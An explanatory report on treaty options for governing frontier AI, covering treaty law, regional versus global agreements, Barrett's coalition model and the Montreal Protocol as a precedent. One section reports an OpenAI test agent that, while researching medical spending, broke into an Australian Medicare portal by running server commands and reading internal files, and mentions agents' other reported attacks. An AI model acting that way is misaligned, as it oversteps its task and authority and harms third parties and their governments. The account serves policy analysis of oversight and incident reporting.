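# Regional and global treaties for governing frontier AI

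## What a treaty on frontier AI has to settle

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse documents and do many other tasks without separate training for each. Training one takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on large amounts of data. The total, called training compute, is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators use training compute as a first filter because models with more of it tend to be more capable and may therefore carry more risk. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*).

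Few companies develop frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, and DeepSeek is among their Chinese competitors. They depend on advanced chips from a handful of suppliers, and they sell or release their models worldwide. Some test their own models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyber attacks, and publish the results. A government can regulate developers in its territory and, to some extent, foreign companies that sell there, but it cannot oblige another government to do the same. States need an agreement to commit each other to such rules, and they need a treaty if they want that agreement to have legal force.

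### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. This definition comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose official text appears in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, most of the Convention's rules record customary law, which binds states because they have long followed it and accept it as binding. This matters for AI because customary rules bind the United States, which has signed the Convention but not ratified it.

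Negotiation ends when the negotiating states adopt a text. Unless they choose otherwise, adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draft it. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough. Many conferences and organisations prefer a consensus rule, under which a decision fails if any participating state objects. Adoption fixes the wording but does not yet oblige any state to carry it out.

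The text then opens for signature. Signature alone can be enough for a routine agreement between two governments, but larger treaties usually also require ratification, the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass the laws it will need. The state then deposits its instrument of ratification with a depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. A state that did not sign can usually accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratifying.

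A treaty typically enters into force, and so begins to bind its parties, once a set number of states have ratified it. Negotiators can also require that certain states be among them. Without that requirement, a frontier AI treaty could enter into force without any state that hosts a frontier developer. If the treaty required ratification by the United States and China, either could prevent it from entering into force. If a treaty does not specify how it enters into force, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound.

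Once in force, the treaty binds its parties, and they may not use their domestic law to justify breaking it. A state that has not consented to the treaty (a non-party) has no duties under it.

Years can pass between a treaty's signature and its entry into force. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention imposes a limited duty in the meantime. A state must refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. The duty applies to a state that has signed subject to ratification, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. It also applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for others, provided the wait is not unduly long. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes the duty as an obligation of good faith.

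This duty is much weaker than a duty to comply. If states signed a treaty capping the training compute of new models, a signatory would not have to enforce the cap before the treaty entered into force. It is less clear whether the signatory could help a domestic company rush through a training run far above the cap before then. Such a run might defeat the treaty's purpose, since the model would already exist when the cap applied, but Article 18 contains no test for deciding whether it does. A signatory that wanted to go ahead could also end its duty by announcing that it would not ratify.

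A state can join a treaty with a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for that state. It might join an AI treaty, for example, but exclude a duty to admit inspectors. A reservation is not allowed if the treaty forbids it or if it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Another party normally counts as having accepted a reservation if it does not object within twelve months. But every party must accept the reservation if only a few states negotiated the treaty and each consented only because all would apply the whole of it. This stricter rule suits an agreement between rivals who will each give something up only if the others do.

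A state may also attach an interpretative declaration, which explains how it understands a provision without changing the provision's effect. A declaration that would in substance release the state from a duty is legally a reservation, whatever the state calls it.

A party normally withdraws from a treaty under the treaty's own terms. If the treaty has no terms for withdrawal, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. After a serious breach, the other parties can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, and a party especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the state at fault. In an AI treaty, these remedies would depend on verification, or checking that others comply, because a party cannot respond to a secret training run that it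 has not found.

### Binding treaties and voluntary commitments

Most international texts on AI do not go through these steps. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) traces a first wave of non-binding principles that led to recommendations from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. A second wave, from 2022, included the declarations of the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 group of large industrial democracies addressed to developers of advanced AI. A government that ignores one of these texts may face political consequences, but it breaks no treaty.

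A document's title does not reliably show whether it is a treaty. States often use the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal duties, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Yet the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. The test is whether the states intended to create legal rights and duties, which can be difficult to establish, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection.

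A voluntary code that sets out detailed practices for developers can be more demanding than a binding treaty that requires very little of its parties.

### Who may join, what they owe and who writes the rules

Negotiators also have to settle who joins the treaty, how strict its duties are, and who has the authority to turn those duties into working rules. These choices are separate, but people often merge them in public debate and assume that a global treaty will be vague and a regional one strict.

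Membership can be as small as two states. Beyond that there are four main patterns:

- A **regional agreement** is one that states make within a regional organisation or among the states of one region. An example is the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution of 1979, which UNECE (2015), the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, counts among its own treaties.
- An **open regional treaty** comes out of a regional organisation, but states from outside the region may join it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted one on AI in May 2024; the Future of Privacy Forum's *The World's First Binding Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives an account of it.
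- A **club agreement** brings together a few states for their capability or shared interest, wherever they lie. The G7's Hiroshima code is a voluntary one. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, observe that such clubs can often set policy sooner because their members are already somewhat aligned.
- A **global agreement** is open to all states and aims to bind nearly all of them. The UN climate convention of 1992 had 192 ratifications when Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester (2008), in *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, examined it as a model for governing another new technology.

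The strictness of the duties varies just as widely. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996) surveyed existing treaties for the climate convention's negotiators. The loosest duties it found were general objectives, such as making unleaded fuel "sufficiently available". A 1985 protocol on sulphur required each party to cut its emissions, or the pollution it sent across its borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993, but let the parties choose how to do so. Some treaties also prescribe the means, down to the design of ballast tanks in oil tankers. An AI treaty could likewise set a general duty to "manage serious risks", require a certain level of security, or name a test that every model above a threshold must pass.

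A treaty also has to settle who fills in the details. The treaty text can include them, as in a convention on pollution from ships that sets the maximum amount of oil a vessel may discharge. The parties can also give the task to a treaty body. Under the whaling convention, a commission sets seasons, protected species and permitted gear by a three-quarters vote, and its rules bind every party that does not object in time. Or each state can write its own rules. A 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides required its parties to set national emission standards based on the best economically feasible technology, and it included guidance on what that technology might be.

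A frontier AI treaty can fix a compute threshold in its text, let a treaty body set it, or leave it to each state, and the choice affects how quickly the rules can change. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it was meant to catch. Scholefield and colleagues cite two researchers, Heim and Koessler, who would revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". Ordinary treaty amendments take longer than that. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment also does not bind existing parties that decline to join it, so different parties could end up with different thresholds. A treaty body with power to change the threshold would avoid both problems, but only if states agreed to be bound by its votes. If each state set its own threshold, none would have to agree to that, but the rules would be uneven.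 Companies might then engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules.

### Frameworks, protocols and annexes

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets aims, principles and institutions, and leaves detailed duties to later protocols or to each state's own law. *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools* (Matz-Lück, 2009) finds that these conventions share characteristics but have no legal definition or fixed model. It adds that they fall under the ordinary law of treaties, which makes them inherently no easier to negotiate than other agreements. According to Abbott and colleagues, a typical framework defines its subject, states the parties' objectives, lists principles for later action, and creates institutions and procedures for carrying out that action. Its duties to regulate are usually general, though duties to report, share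 information or support research can be quite specific.

A treaty's main institution is normally a conference of the parties, which meets regularly to review, interpret and develop the treaty. Work on the next agreement often begins there.

A protocol, in this setting, is a later treaty that is attached to the framework and sets specific duties for the states that join it. The standard example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which is attached to the ozone convention of 1985. Because a protocol is a separate treaty, it needs its own ratifications, and a party to the framework can choose not to join. The word is also used for treaties that only amend an earlier one, and some protocols are open to states that never joined the earlier treaty.

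An annex is an attachment to a treaty or protocol, usually for technical material such as lists, limits and methods. It may be binding or only advisory. The 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds has one mandatory annex and three advisory ones. Annexes suit material that will need frequent revision, since a treaty can allow its parties to change them by vote. For instance, the parties to the 1972 convention on dumping waste at sea can amend its lists of prohibited and restricted wastes by a two-thirds majority.

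A framework convention has the same legal status as any other convention and binds from its own entry into force, even before any protocol follows, according to a Geneva Graduate Institute briefing (2021) on a possible pandemic treaty. But the framework may contain little to enforce, and protocols take time to negotiate and then bring into force, unless states negotiate them alongside the framework.

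"Regional" and "framework" answer different questions, one about membership and the other about design, and existing law has every combination of the two:

| Instrument | Membership | Content | Source of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention (1992) | Global | Aims and reporting duties, no binding emission cuts | Later protocols and decisions of the parties |
| Air pollution convention (1979) | Regional | A general framework | Eight protocols |
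| Whaling convention (1946) | Global | Specific limits on hunting | A commission, by vote |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Regional | Detailed duties for companies | The law itself and EU bodies |

The EU AI Act is an EU law, not a treaty, although the EU's power to pass it rests on treaties among its members. Not every regional law is detailed. The EU's Water Framework Directive, for example, takes the framework form, though it is not a treaty either.

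States rarely get wide membership, strict duties and legal force all at once. Abbott and colleagues, drawing on work by Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal, describe three ways to start without one of these and strengthen it later. A framework convention is binding and has many members, but gives them few duties at first. A soft-law agreement can have many members and strict duties, but has no legal force. A plurilateral treaty, a binding treaty among a limited group, has strict duties and legal force but leaves out most states. Which element negotiators can postpone for frontier AI depends on where its developers are and how soon the rules have to work.

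## The arguments for regional and for global agreements

Supporters of a global agreement on frontier AI argue that harm crosses borders, that companies can move to escape strict rules, and that one permissive state can undo the restraint of the others. Supporters of regional and club agreements argue that a smaller group can agree on more, that shared law makes enforcement possible, that rival systems of rules can be compared with each other, and that a few states hold most of the capability anyway. These arguments do not all support the same kind of duty. A duty to warn other states of an incident is most useful if it covers every state, while a duty to restrain development may need to cover only the states that host developers.

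### Harm across borders: the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of its own actions, such as searching the web and running code. OpenAI was testing this agent internally, without the safeguards usual in public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings,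 obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The incident is therefore weak evidence that frontier AI does grave harm abroad, but better evidence that a model can cause harm across a border before it goes on sale. Rules that apply to products on sale might not cover a model that is still in testing.

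Australia learned of the breach late. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of past test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. It attributed that second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

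OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents was at their discretion and that they would welcome a duty to report them. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reported this in *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, citing Reuters.

A treaty binds states, so it could have controlled OpenAI's testing only through the law of a state with power over the company. Australia and its neighbours could only have agreed conditions on access to their own markets. A club or global agreement could have required the United States to regulate internal testing by American developers, but only if the United States had ratified it, so US membership mattered more than the number of members.

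American authorities can take legal action against OpenAI. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November 2026 over its AI agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at least 80 other cyber incidents. According to *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to properly safeguard and oversee its testing. But a lawsuit after the event does not give a foreign government a right to early warning.

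A duty to warn raises a different problem of membership, because nobody could have known in advance which country the agent would enter. If the United States, Britain and Japan had agreed to report AI incidents to one another, Australia would still have had no right to hear about this one. An agreement would have protected Australia only if it were a member or if the members had promised to warn any affected state, including non-parties. The incident supports a global duty to warn more clearly than it supports global limits on development. Such a duty would also require little of states. The host state would have to make its developers report incidents, and every other state would need a contact point monitored at all hours.

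Even so, a reporting deadline counted from the day of discovery could have shortened only the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, not the 54 days before that. To give an earlier warning, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents closely enough to notice the breach, and a treaty that required such monitoring would intrude much further into how companies work.

### Companies that move and states that let them

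The second premise for global agreement is that companies will engage in regulatory arbitrage. A developer could avoid strict rules on training by renting or building data centres abroad, without moving its headquarters.

How easily developers can escape a law by moving work abroad depends on what the law regulates. Most proposals regulate models above some threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for regulating the company instead. He notes that models change almost weekly, and that thresholds written before "reasoning" models, which developers improve through large amounts of further training, missed some of the most capable ones. Rules for the whole company would cover all its models, including those it uses only internally. They would also make arbitrage harder, because a developer would have to move the company itself,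 not just one training run, to escape its home state's law. Ball adds that frontier developers are relatively easy for regulators to identify because there are so few of them.

States can also regulate foreign companies as a condition of doing business. On 10 November 2026, after the Medicare breach, the Australian government announced plans for mandatory protections that would apply to every frontier AI company wishing to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include security controls at all stages of development, independent evaluation of models and rapid notice of incidents. A company could respond by leaving the market, and the threat to leave has more force against one medium-sized country than against a large bloc such as the EU. But Australia has some leverage, because OpenAI is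 involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

The strength of the third premise, that one permissive state can undo the restraint of others, depends on the kind of harm. Harm from incidents like the Medicare breach accumulates, so if most states made their developers monitor agents properly, there would be fewer break-ins even if one state refused. The premise is much stronger for a model that could help people build a biological weapon and that anyone could copy, because one release would be enough to undo the other states' restraint.

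Permissive states can also weaken others' rules through competition, because a government may relax its own if it fears that a rival will overtake it. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) warns of a race to the bottom in which states put technological superiority ahead of ethics.

A permissive state can do little damage at the frontier without a frontier developer, which is the main reason to think a club of capable states might be enough. But this advantage is temporary for any particular capability. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 per cent a year, while the cost of computing also falls. He expects a capability that is expensive today to cost roughly a tenth as much within twelve months. If he is even roughly right, a club can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but cannot stop it for long. The club's members would still usually encounter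 new capabilities first, and they could use the delay to test models and prepare defences, which other states would also need.

### What a smaller group can agree and enforce

The members of a club are usually somewhat aligned already, while a global agreement has to bridge wider differences. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, describe an American approach to the digital world that relies on markets, a European one that relies on rights and a Chinese one that relies on state control. An agreement that has to satisfy all three is likely to be written in general terms.

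A small group of countries may still fail to agree. Even within the EU, France, Germany and Italy had misgivings about how the AI Act treated general-purpose models. A treaty between the United States and China would have the fewest possible parties, but the two are strategic rivals. Shared interests make agreement easier, but countries in the same region may not have them.

The argument about enforcement has a similar limit. The EU can attach fines to its AI Act because its members have already given it the power to make law for them. Other regional organisations do not gain that power by adopting a treaty. Csernatoni says the Council of Europe's AI convention can be criticised for setting only minimum standards, and finds that it lacks a strong system for reporting and enforcing compliance.

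Governments might also learn which rules work if there are several sets to compare. Ball makes a version of this argument for a single country, proposing that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers would join voluntarily and receive some protection from lawsuits over misuse by customers. The bodies could compete on cost, standards and methods of checking. States could learn from each other in the same way. China, for example, has already relaxed some of its rules on AI content out of concern that they would hold back its companies, according to Klein and Patrick.

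Comparing regional rules requires evidence, however. If companies can choose which incidents to disclose, a country with few reported incidents may have safe developers or developers that do not report. A common duty to report would make regional experiments more informative. Another problem is that a region that tries lax rules keeps the economic benefits, while other countries may suffer some of the harm if the experiment fails.

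### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

A state can accept all the arguments about cross-border harm and still prefer to stay out of a treaty, because it then benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Economists call this free-riding. Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) examines how many states will join a treaty when no higher authority can make them. Such a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member can do better by leaving and no outsider can do better by joining.

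The states in his model are equal, and each either restrains itself or does not. One state's restraint gives a benefit of *d* to each restrained state and *b* to each unrestrained state, and the cost of restraint is *c*. If *z* states restrain themselves, each of them receives *dz − c*, and each of the others receives *bz*.

In an example with ten states, *b* and *d* equal 1 and *c* equals 3.5. A state that exercises restraint loses 3.5 and gives all ten states, including itself, a gain of 1. No state will act alone, because it would lose a net 2.5. If all ten acted, each would gain a net 6.5.

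The states first decide whether to join the agreement. The members then choose together whether to restrain themselves, while the outsiders choose separately and never choose restraint.

| States that restrain themselves | Each member receives | Each outsider receives | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders | 65 |

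Three members would lose by restraining themselves, so they would not do it. Four would gain 0.5 each, and this group is stable because if one state left, the other three would no longer gain from restraint and would stop, leaving the state that left with 0. A fifth state would receive 1.5 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it stays out. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above *c/d*, provided that there are enough states. Here, a treaty of four achieves 26 of a possible 65.

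If the members tried to get everyone in by refusing to let the treaty enter into force until all ten states had joined, the threat would not be credible. If nine had joined and the tenth refused, the nine could still gain 5.5 each by going ahead, but nothing by giving up. The tenth state would know that they would want to renegotiate.

A penalty on outsiders can solve the problem. Each additional state that joins gives up 3.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint, a net loss of 2.5 however many members there are. Once the first four have joined, any penalty above 2.5 therefore makes the remaining states better off joining. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used trade restrictions against non-parties in this way; Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate had no equivalent. Outsiders would believe in an AI treaty's penalty only if members were willing to impose it even when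 it hurt their own companies.

The model also gives a reason to be wary of treaties that nearly everyone joins. When the cost of restraint rises from 3.5 to 8.5, the stable group grows from four states to nine, but the most that all ten could gain together falls from 65 to 15. Membership is wide because each state's participation is barely worthwhile unless almost all the others take part. Barrett concludes that full cooperation among the world's 200 or so states can sustain itself only when the total gains are small. He had already found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties achieve little if many countries share the resource.

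Regional agreements can improve the result in this example. If two separate groups of four form, each member receives 4.5, because eight states now restrain themselves. If a member leaves, its three partners stop restraining themselves and it receives only the 4 that comes from the other group, so both groups are stable. A single treaty of all eight would be unstable, because the remaining seven would still gain from restraint and continue it, so a state that left would receive 7. The result for two groups depends on each group acting independently and on every act of restraint having the same value. But VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, which analyses two environmental agreements side by side, reports that Barrett's result still holds when there are many players.

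### Which states join

Unlike the ten states in the example, the states involved in frontier AI are not equal, and Barrett acknowledges that real countries are not symmetric. If two of the ten states host almost all the developers, restraint by either of them might give every state a benefit of 4, while restraint by any of the other eight gives every state 0.25. Restraint by all ten would still give each state a total benefit of 10, before costs. An agreement between the two large states would deliver 8 of that, compared with 2 for an agreement among the eight smaller ones.

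Suppose restraint costs each large state 6. Neither will act alone, because a state that did would lose 2. If both act, each gains 2. The agreement between them is stable because if one left, the other would stop too, and the state that left would lose its gain. This agreement provides four fifths of the possible benefit, but it would look like a failure beside the agreement of eight states if they were compared by number of ratifications.

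Its weakness is that neither large state can be replaced. If one of them believed it would give up 9 by restraining itself, perhaps because it expected to win a decisive lead, it would lose 1 by taking part, and the agreement would collapse. The eight smaller states would have good reason to prevent this, since each receives 8 from the large states' restraint. They could offset the loss by contributing a little over 0.125 each, though each would prefer to leave this to the other seven. Wider membership could therefore help even when the smaller states have no frontier developers to restrain.

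Inequality between countries need not change how many join a treaty. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, a CESifo working paper about states that anticipate one another's decisions, finds that certain differences between countries do not affect the number of signatories. Two treaties could therefore have the same number of members but very different effects.

Rivalry makes the problem harder than Barrett's basic model suggests, because the model includes what a state gains from others' restraint but not what it might gain by getting ahead of them. In the original example with ten equal states, suppose that staying out also gave the fifth state a technological lead worth 2. It would then receive 6 outside the agreement and 1.5 inside it, so the penalty would have to exceed 4.5. The spread of AI capabilities adds to the difficulty, because once a third state has a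 frontier developer, a treaty between the first two covers less of the risk and each of them has more to lose by complying.

### Breadth against depth

The academic dispute over whether a treaty can have both many members and strict duties began with a question about compliance. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties because they accept a norm of doing so, and that sanctions have little to do with it. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance was high because states were "avoiding deep cooperation", meaning treaties that make their parties behave very differently from how they would behave otherwise. In their view, states rarely made commitments that would need enforcement.

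By this argument, a broad AI treaty might have an excellent record of compliance and still achieve almost nothing. For example, if every party promised only to "manage serious risks", each could say it was already doing so.

Barrett thinks both sides left something out. The Chayeses considered compliance but not free-riding, while Downs and his colleagues treated the two as one problem. A norm may oblige a state to keep a treaty it has joined, but no norm obliges it to join. When Barrett assumes that every member complies perfectly, the treaty in the example still has only four members. He concludes that deep cooperation can fail even if the Chayeses are right about compliance. A government's good record of keeping treaties is therefore weak evidence of whether it would join one that limited its own frontier AI developers.

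The conflict between breadth and depth is less severe when parties can accept different duties. A treaty open to all states could require every party to report incidents and keep a contact point, and require only the hosts of frontier developers to limit training. The shared duties would be light, and only a few states would bear the heavier one. These host states would probably resist giving other parties an equal vote on limits that applied only to hosts.

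If states instead began with a small, strict treaty and widened it later, latecomers would have to accept rules that others had written. Csernatoni raises a similar concern about the Council of Europe's convention, asking whether countries such as those in the BRICS+ group of emerging economies would want to join or have enough influence.

### One institution or many

A global agreement does not need a single global institution, but many early proposals assumed one. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI suggested a body for "superintelligence" modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea.

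Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined the choice between a central institution and a fragmented system in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They cited efficiency and political power as advantages of a central institution, and said a well-designed one might also coordinate policy and discourage forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever organisation suits them. But they warned that a central institution could be slow and brittle, and that it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide participation. They concluded that much depended on its design, because a poorly designed institution that states could not easily replace might be worse than a fragmented system.

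By 2024, Klein and Patrick thought the search for a single solution had faded. They instead expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping international arrangements with different members, purposes and principles, none of them in charge of the rest. Climate policy already works this way, with the UN climate convention, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks, and smaller groups of governments, cities and companies.

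They give three reasons why this would suit AI. Different institutions can work on scientific assessment, access to the technology and military uses at the same time. Membership can vary with the issue, so that some bodies include every state and others only those with the relevant capability. And work can begin without a treaty, which they consider impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Voluntary norms could develop into firmer rules as the technology changes.

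Klein and Patrick also see two disadvantages. Because no one directs the institutions as a whole, they may duplicate some work and leave other work undone. States that dislike one body can also turn to another or set up a competitor. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented. Csernatoni is more critical of the existing collection of summits and codes, which she thinks lets companies choose the guidelines they prefer. She proposes that each organisation find a distinct role and that formal mechanisms coordinate their work.

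The Medicare breach is an example of what the many international principles and codes on AI had left undone by June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic considered it their own choice whether to report such an incident. A central institution alone would not have changed that, because some state would still have had to require the company to report, and someone would have had to pass the report to Australia. A regime complex could do both if its members clearly assigned those tasks.

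### Arbitrage against fragmentation

Having many sets of rules creates two problems that governments cannot easily reduce together: arbitrage, where companies choose to operate under the weakest rules, and fragmentation, where they face different and sometimes conflicting requirements in each market. A state can limit arbitrage by applying its own strict rules to foreign companies, but this adds to the requirements those companies already face. It can reduce fragmentation by accepting compliance with another country's rules, but companies may then choose the weakest rules it accepts.

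Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that competition over AI will force governments and companies to trade these risks off against each other. He draws on the history of competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing. He suggests that countries with similar interests may form clubs to harmonise their rules, but that high stakes and differing interests will work against harmonisation and push states towards isolation.

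Australia's plan shows the advantage of acting alone, since its government can demand notice of the next incident without waiting for the United States or a treaty. But if dozens of countries did the same, a developer might have to report one incident under dozens of definitions and deadlines. A club of countries could agree on one standard report to send to every affected government.

Even if governments agreed on the form of incident reports, they would still have to decide how they may use the contents. The review that Australia ordered after the Medicare breach recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. It also suggested a new criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Piper Alderman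 notes that the government's announcement did not address limits on the use of information from incident reports. If a company expected one participating government to prosecute it based on a report, it might tell all of them less.

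## Framework conventions on ozone, climate and tobacco, and proposals to copy them for AI

Governments that cannot yet agree on limits for frontier AI could start with a framework convention, a treaty that commits them to work out those limits. States have used such conventions for the ozone layer, the climate and tobacco, with very different results. Some researchers and campaigners now want one for AI.

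### How the steps are supposed to work

A framework convention starts with an aim that nearly every state can accept. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985, required parties to take "appropriate measures" against activities that harm the ozone layer. It did not require them to cut any particular chemical, so a government could join before it knew what cuts would cost.

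The convention also creates a conference of the parties and a secretariat, which organises the meetings and handles the paperwork, so states do not have to set up a new negotiation each time a problem arises. Drawing on the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, Villalobos and Maas add that members also know they will have a seat in later talks, although they lose some freedom to choose different negotiating partners for each issue.

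Between meetings, the parties share research and appoint experts to assess it. This helps with the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a new technology to write good rules, but by the time they know enough, people depend on it so heavily that it is hard to change. A framework convention gives governments time to learn, but they may use up the years when rules would have been easiest to impose.

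Framework conventions leave firm duties to later protocols. Villalobos and Maas warn that some states may ratify a vague convention and then refuse every protocol that would give it substance. They also cite Matz-Lück's view that the need for a framework is a sign of political stalemate, so negotiators should expect trouble over the protocols too. If she is right, many framework conventions progress slowly partly because states choose them for problems that are hard to agree on.

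### Ozone: from a general promise to a phase-out

Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two and a half years after the Vienna Convention. It covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Each party had to cap its consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. For halons, parties only had to cap consumption at the 1986 level, starting in 1992. The British government printed the original text as the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

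Under the Montreal Protocol, a party's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, with each substance weighted by its power to destroy ozone. Ten tonnes of CFC-11, which has a weight of 1, counted as ten, while ten tonnes of CFC-115, which has a weight of 0.6, counted as six. Parties could therefore decide which CFCs to cut first, as long as the weighted total fell. Negotiators on AI have no comparable unit of harm, since training compute measures only what goes into a model.

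The protocol could enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations, together accounting for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it by then. States met both conditions in time. A simple count of ratifications could have brought the protocol into force among countries that hardly used CFCs. The consumption requirement ensured that it covered most of that consumption from the start, and the fixed base year meant that no state could gain influence by consuming more.

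A frontier AI treaty could weight ratifications by each state's share of the computing power used for frontier training. But these shares can change quickly, so a base year chosen at signature might be out of date by the time enough states had ratified.

#### Trade with non-parties

Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, to ban as well, and consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when it calculated its consumption. A country that produced 100 tonnes and sold 30 of them to a non-party would have reported consumption of 70 tonnes in 1992 and 100 in 1993.

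These penalties made staying out less attractive, as in Barrett's model. But the parties could exempt a non-party that met the same limits and supplied the data to prove it. The penalties therefore targeted a country's use of the chemicals more than its refusal to join. A similar exemption would be useful in an AI treaty, since some governments may be willing to follow the rules but unable to get the treaty through their legislatures.

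Countries also gained no advantage by joining late, because they immediately had to meet all the limits that already applied to the original parties. No party could make reservations.

#### The delay for developing countries

A developing country could postpone each limit by ten years as long as its annual consumption of the chemicals stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. This allowed large countries to increase their use a great deal. One with a billion people could have used up to 300,000 weighted tonnes a year.

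Even so, neither China nor India was among the parties to the Montreal Protocol that the British government listed in March 1990. In London that June, the parties agreed to add a fund to help developing countries pay to comply, as well as obligations on technology transfer. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that money mattered, though both countries also faced tightening trade limits.

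The ten-year delay would be much harder to copy for AI than the fund. A country that used CFCs for ten more years did some extra damage, but its later cuts still helped. Ten years without limits on frontier training could let a country build the model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Other parties could offer that country money or access to AI systems instead of a delay.

#### Changing the limits by vote

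The parties could tighten the limits on listed chemicals without further ratification. They had to try for consensus first. If that failed, two thirds of the parties voting could decide, provided they represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The decision then bound every party, including those that voted against it, and normally took effect six months after the depositary notified them.

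The parties used this power heavily. In 1987, they had promised only to halve their use of CFCs and hold their use of halons steady. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in a consolidated text that includes changes made up to 2018, required them to cut the original CFCs to 25 per cent of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996. The CFC limits exempted agreed essential uses and some production for developing countries. Halons had to reach zero by 1994.

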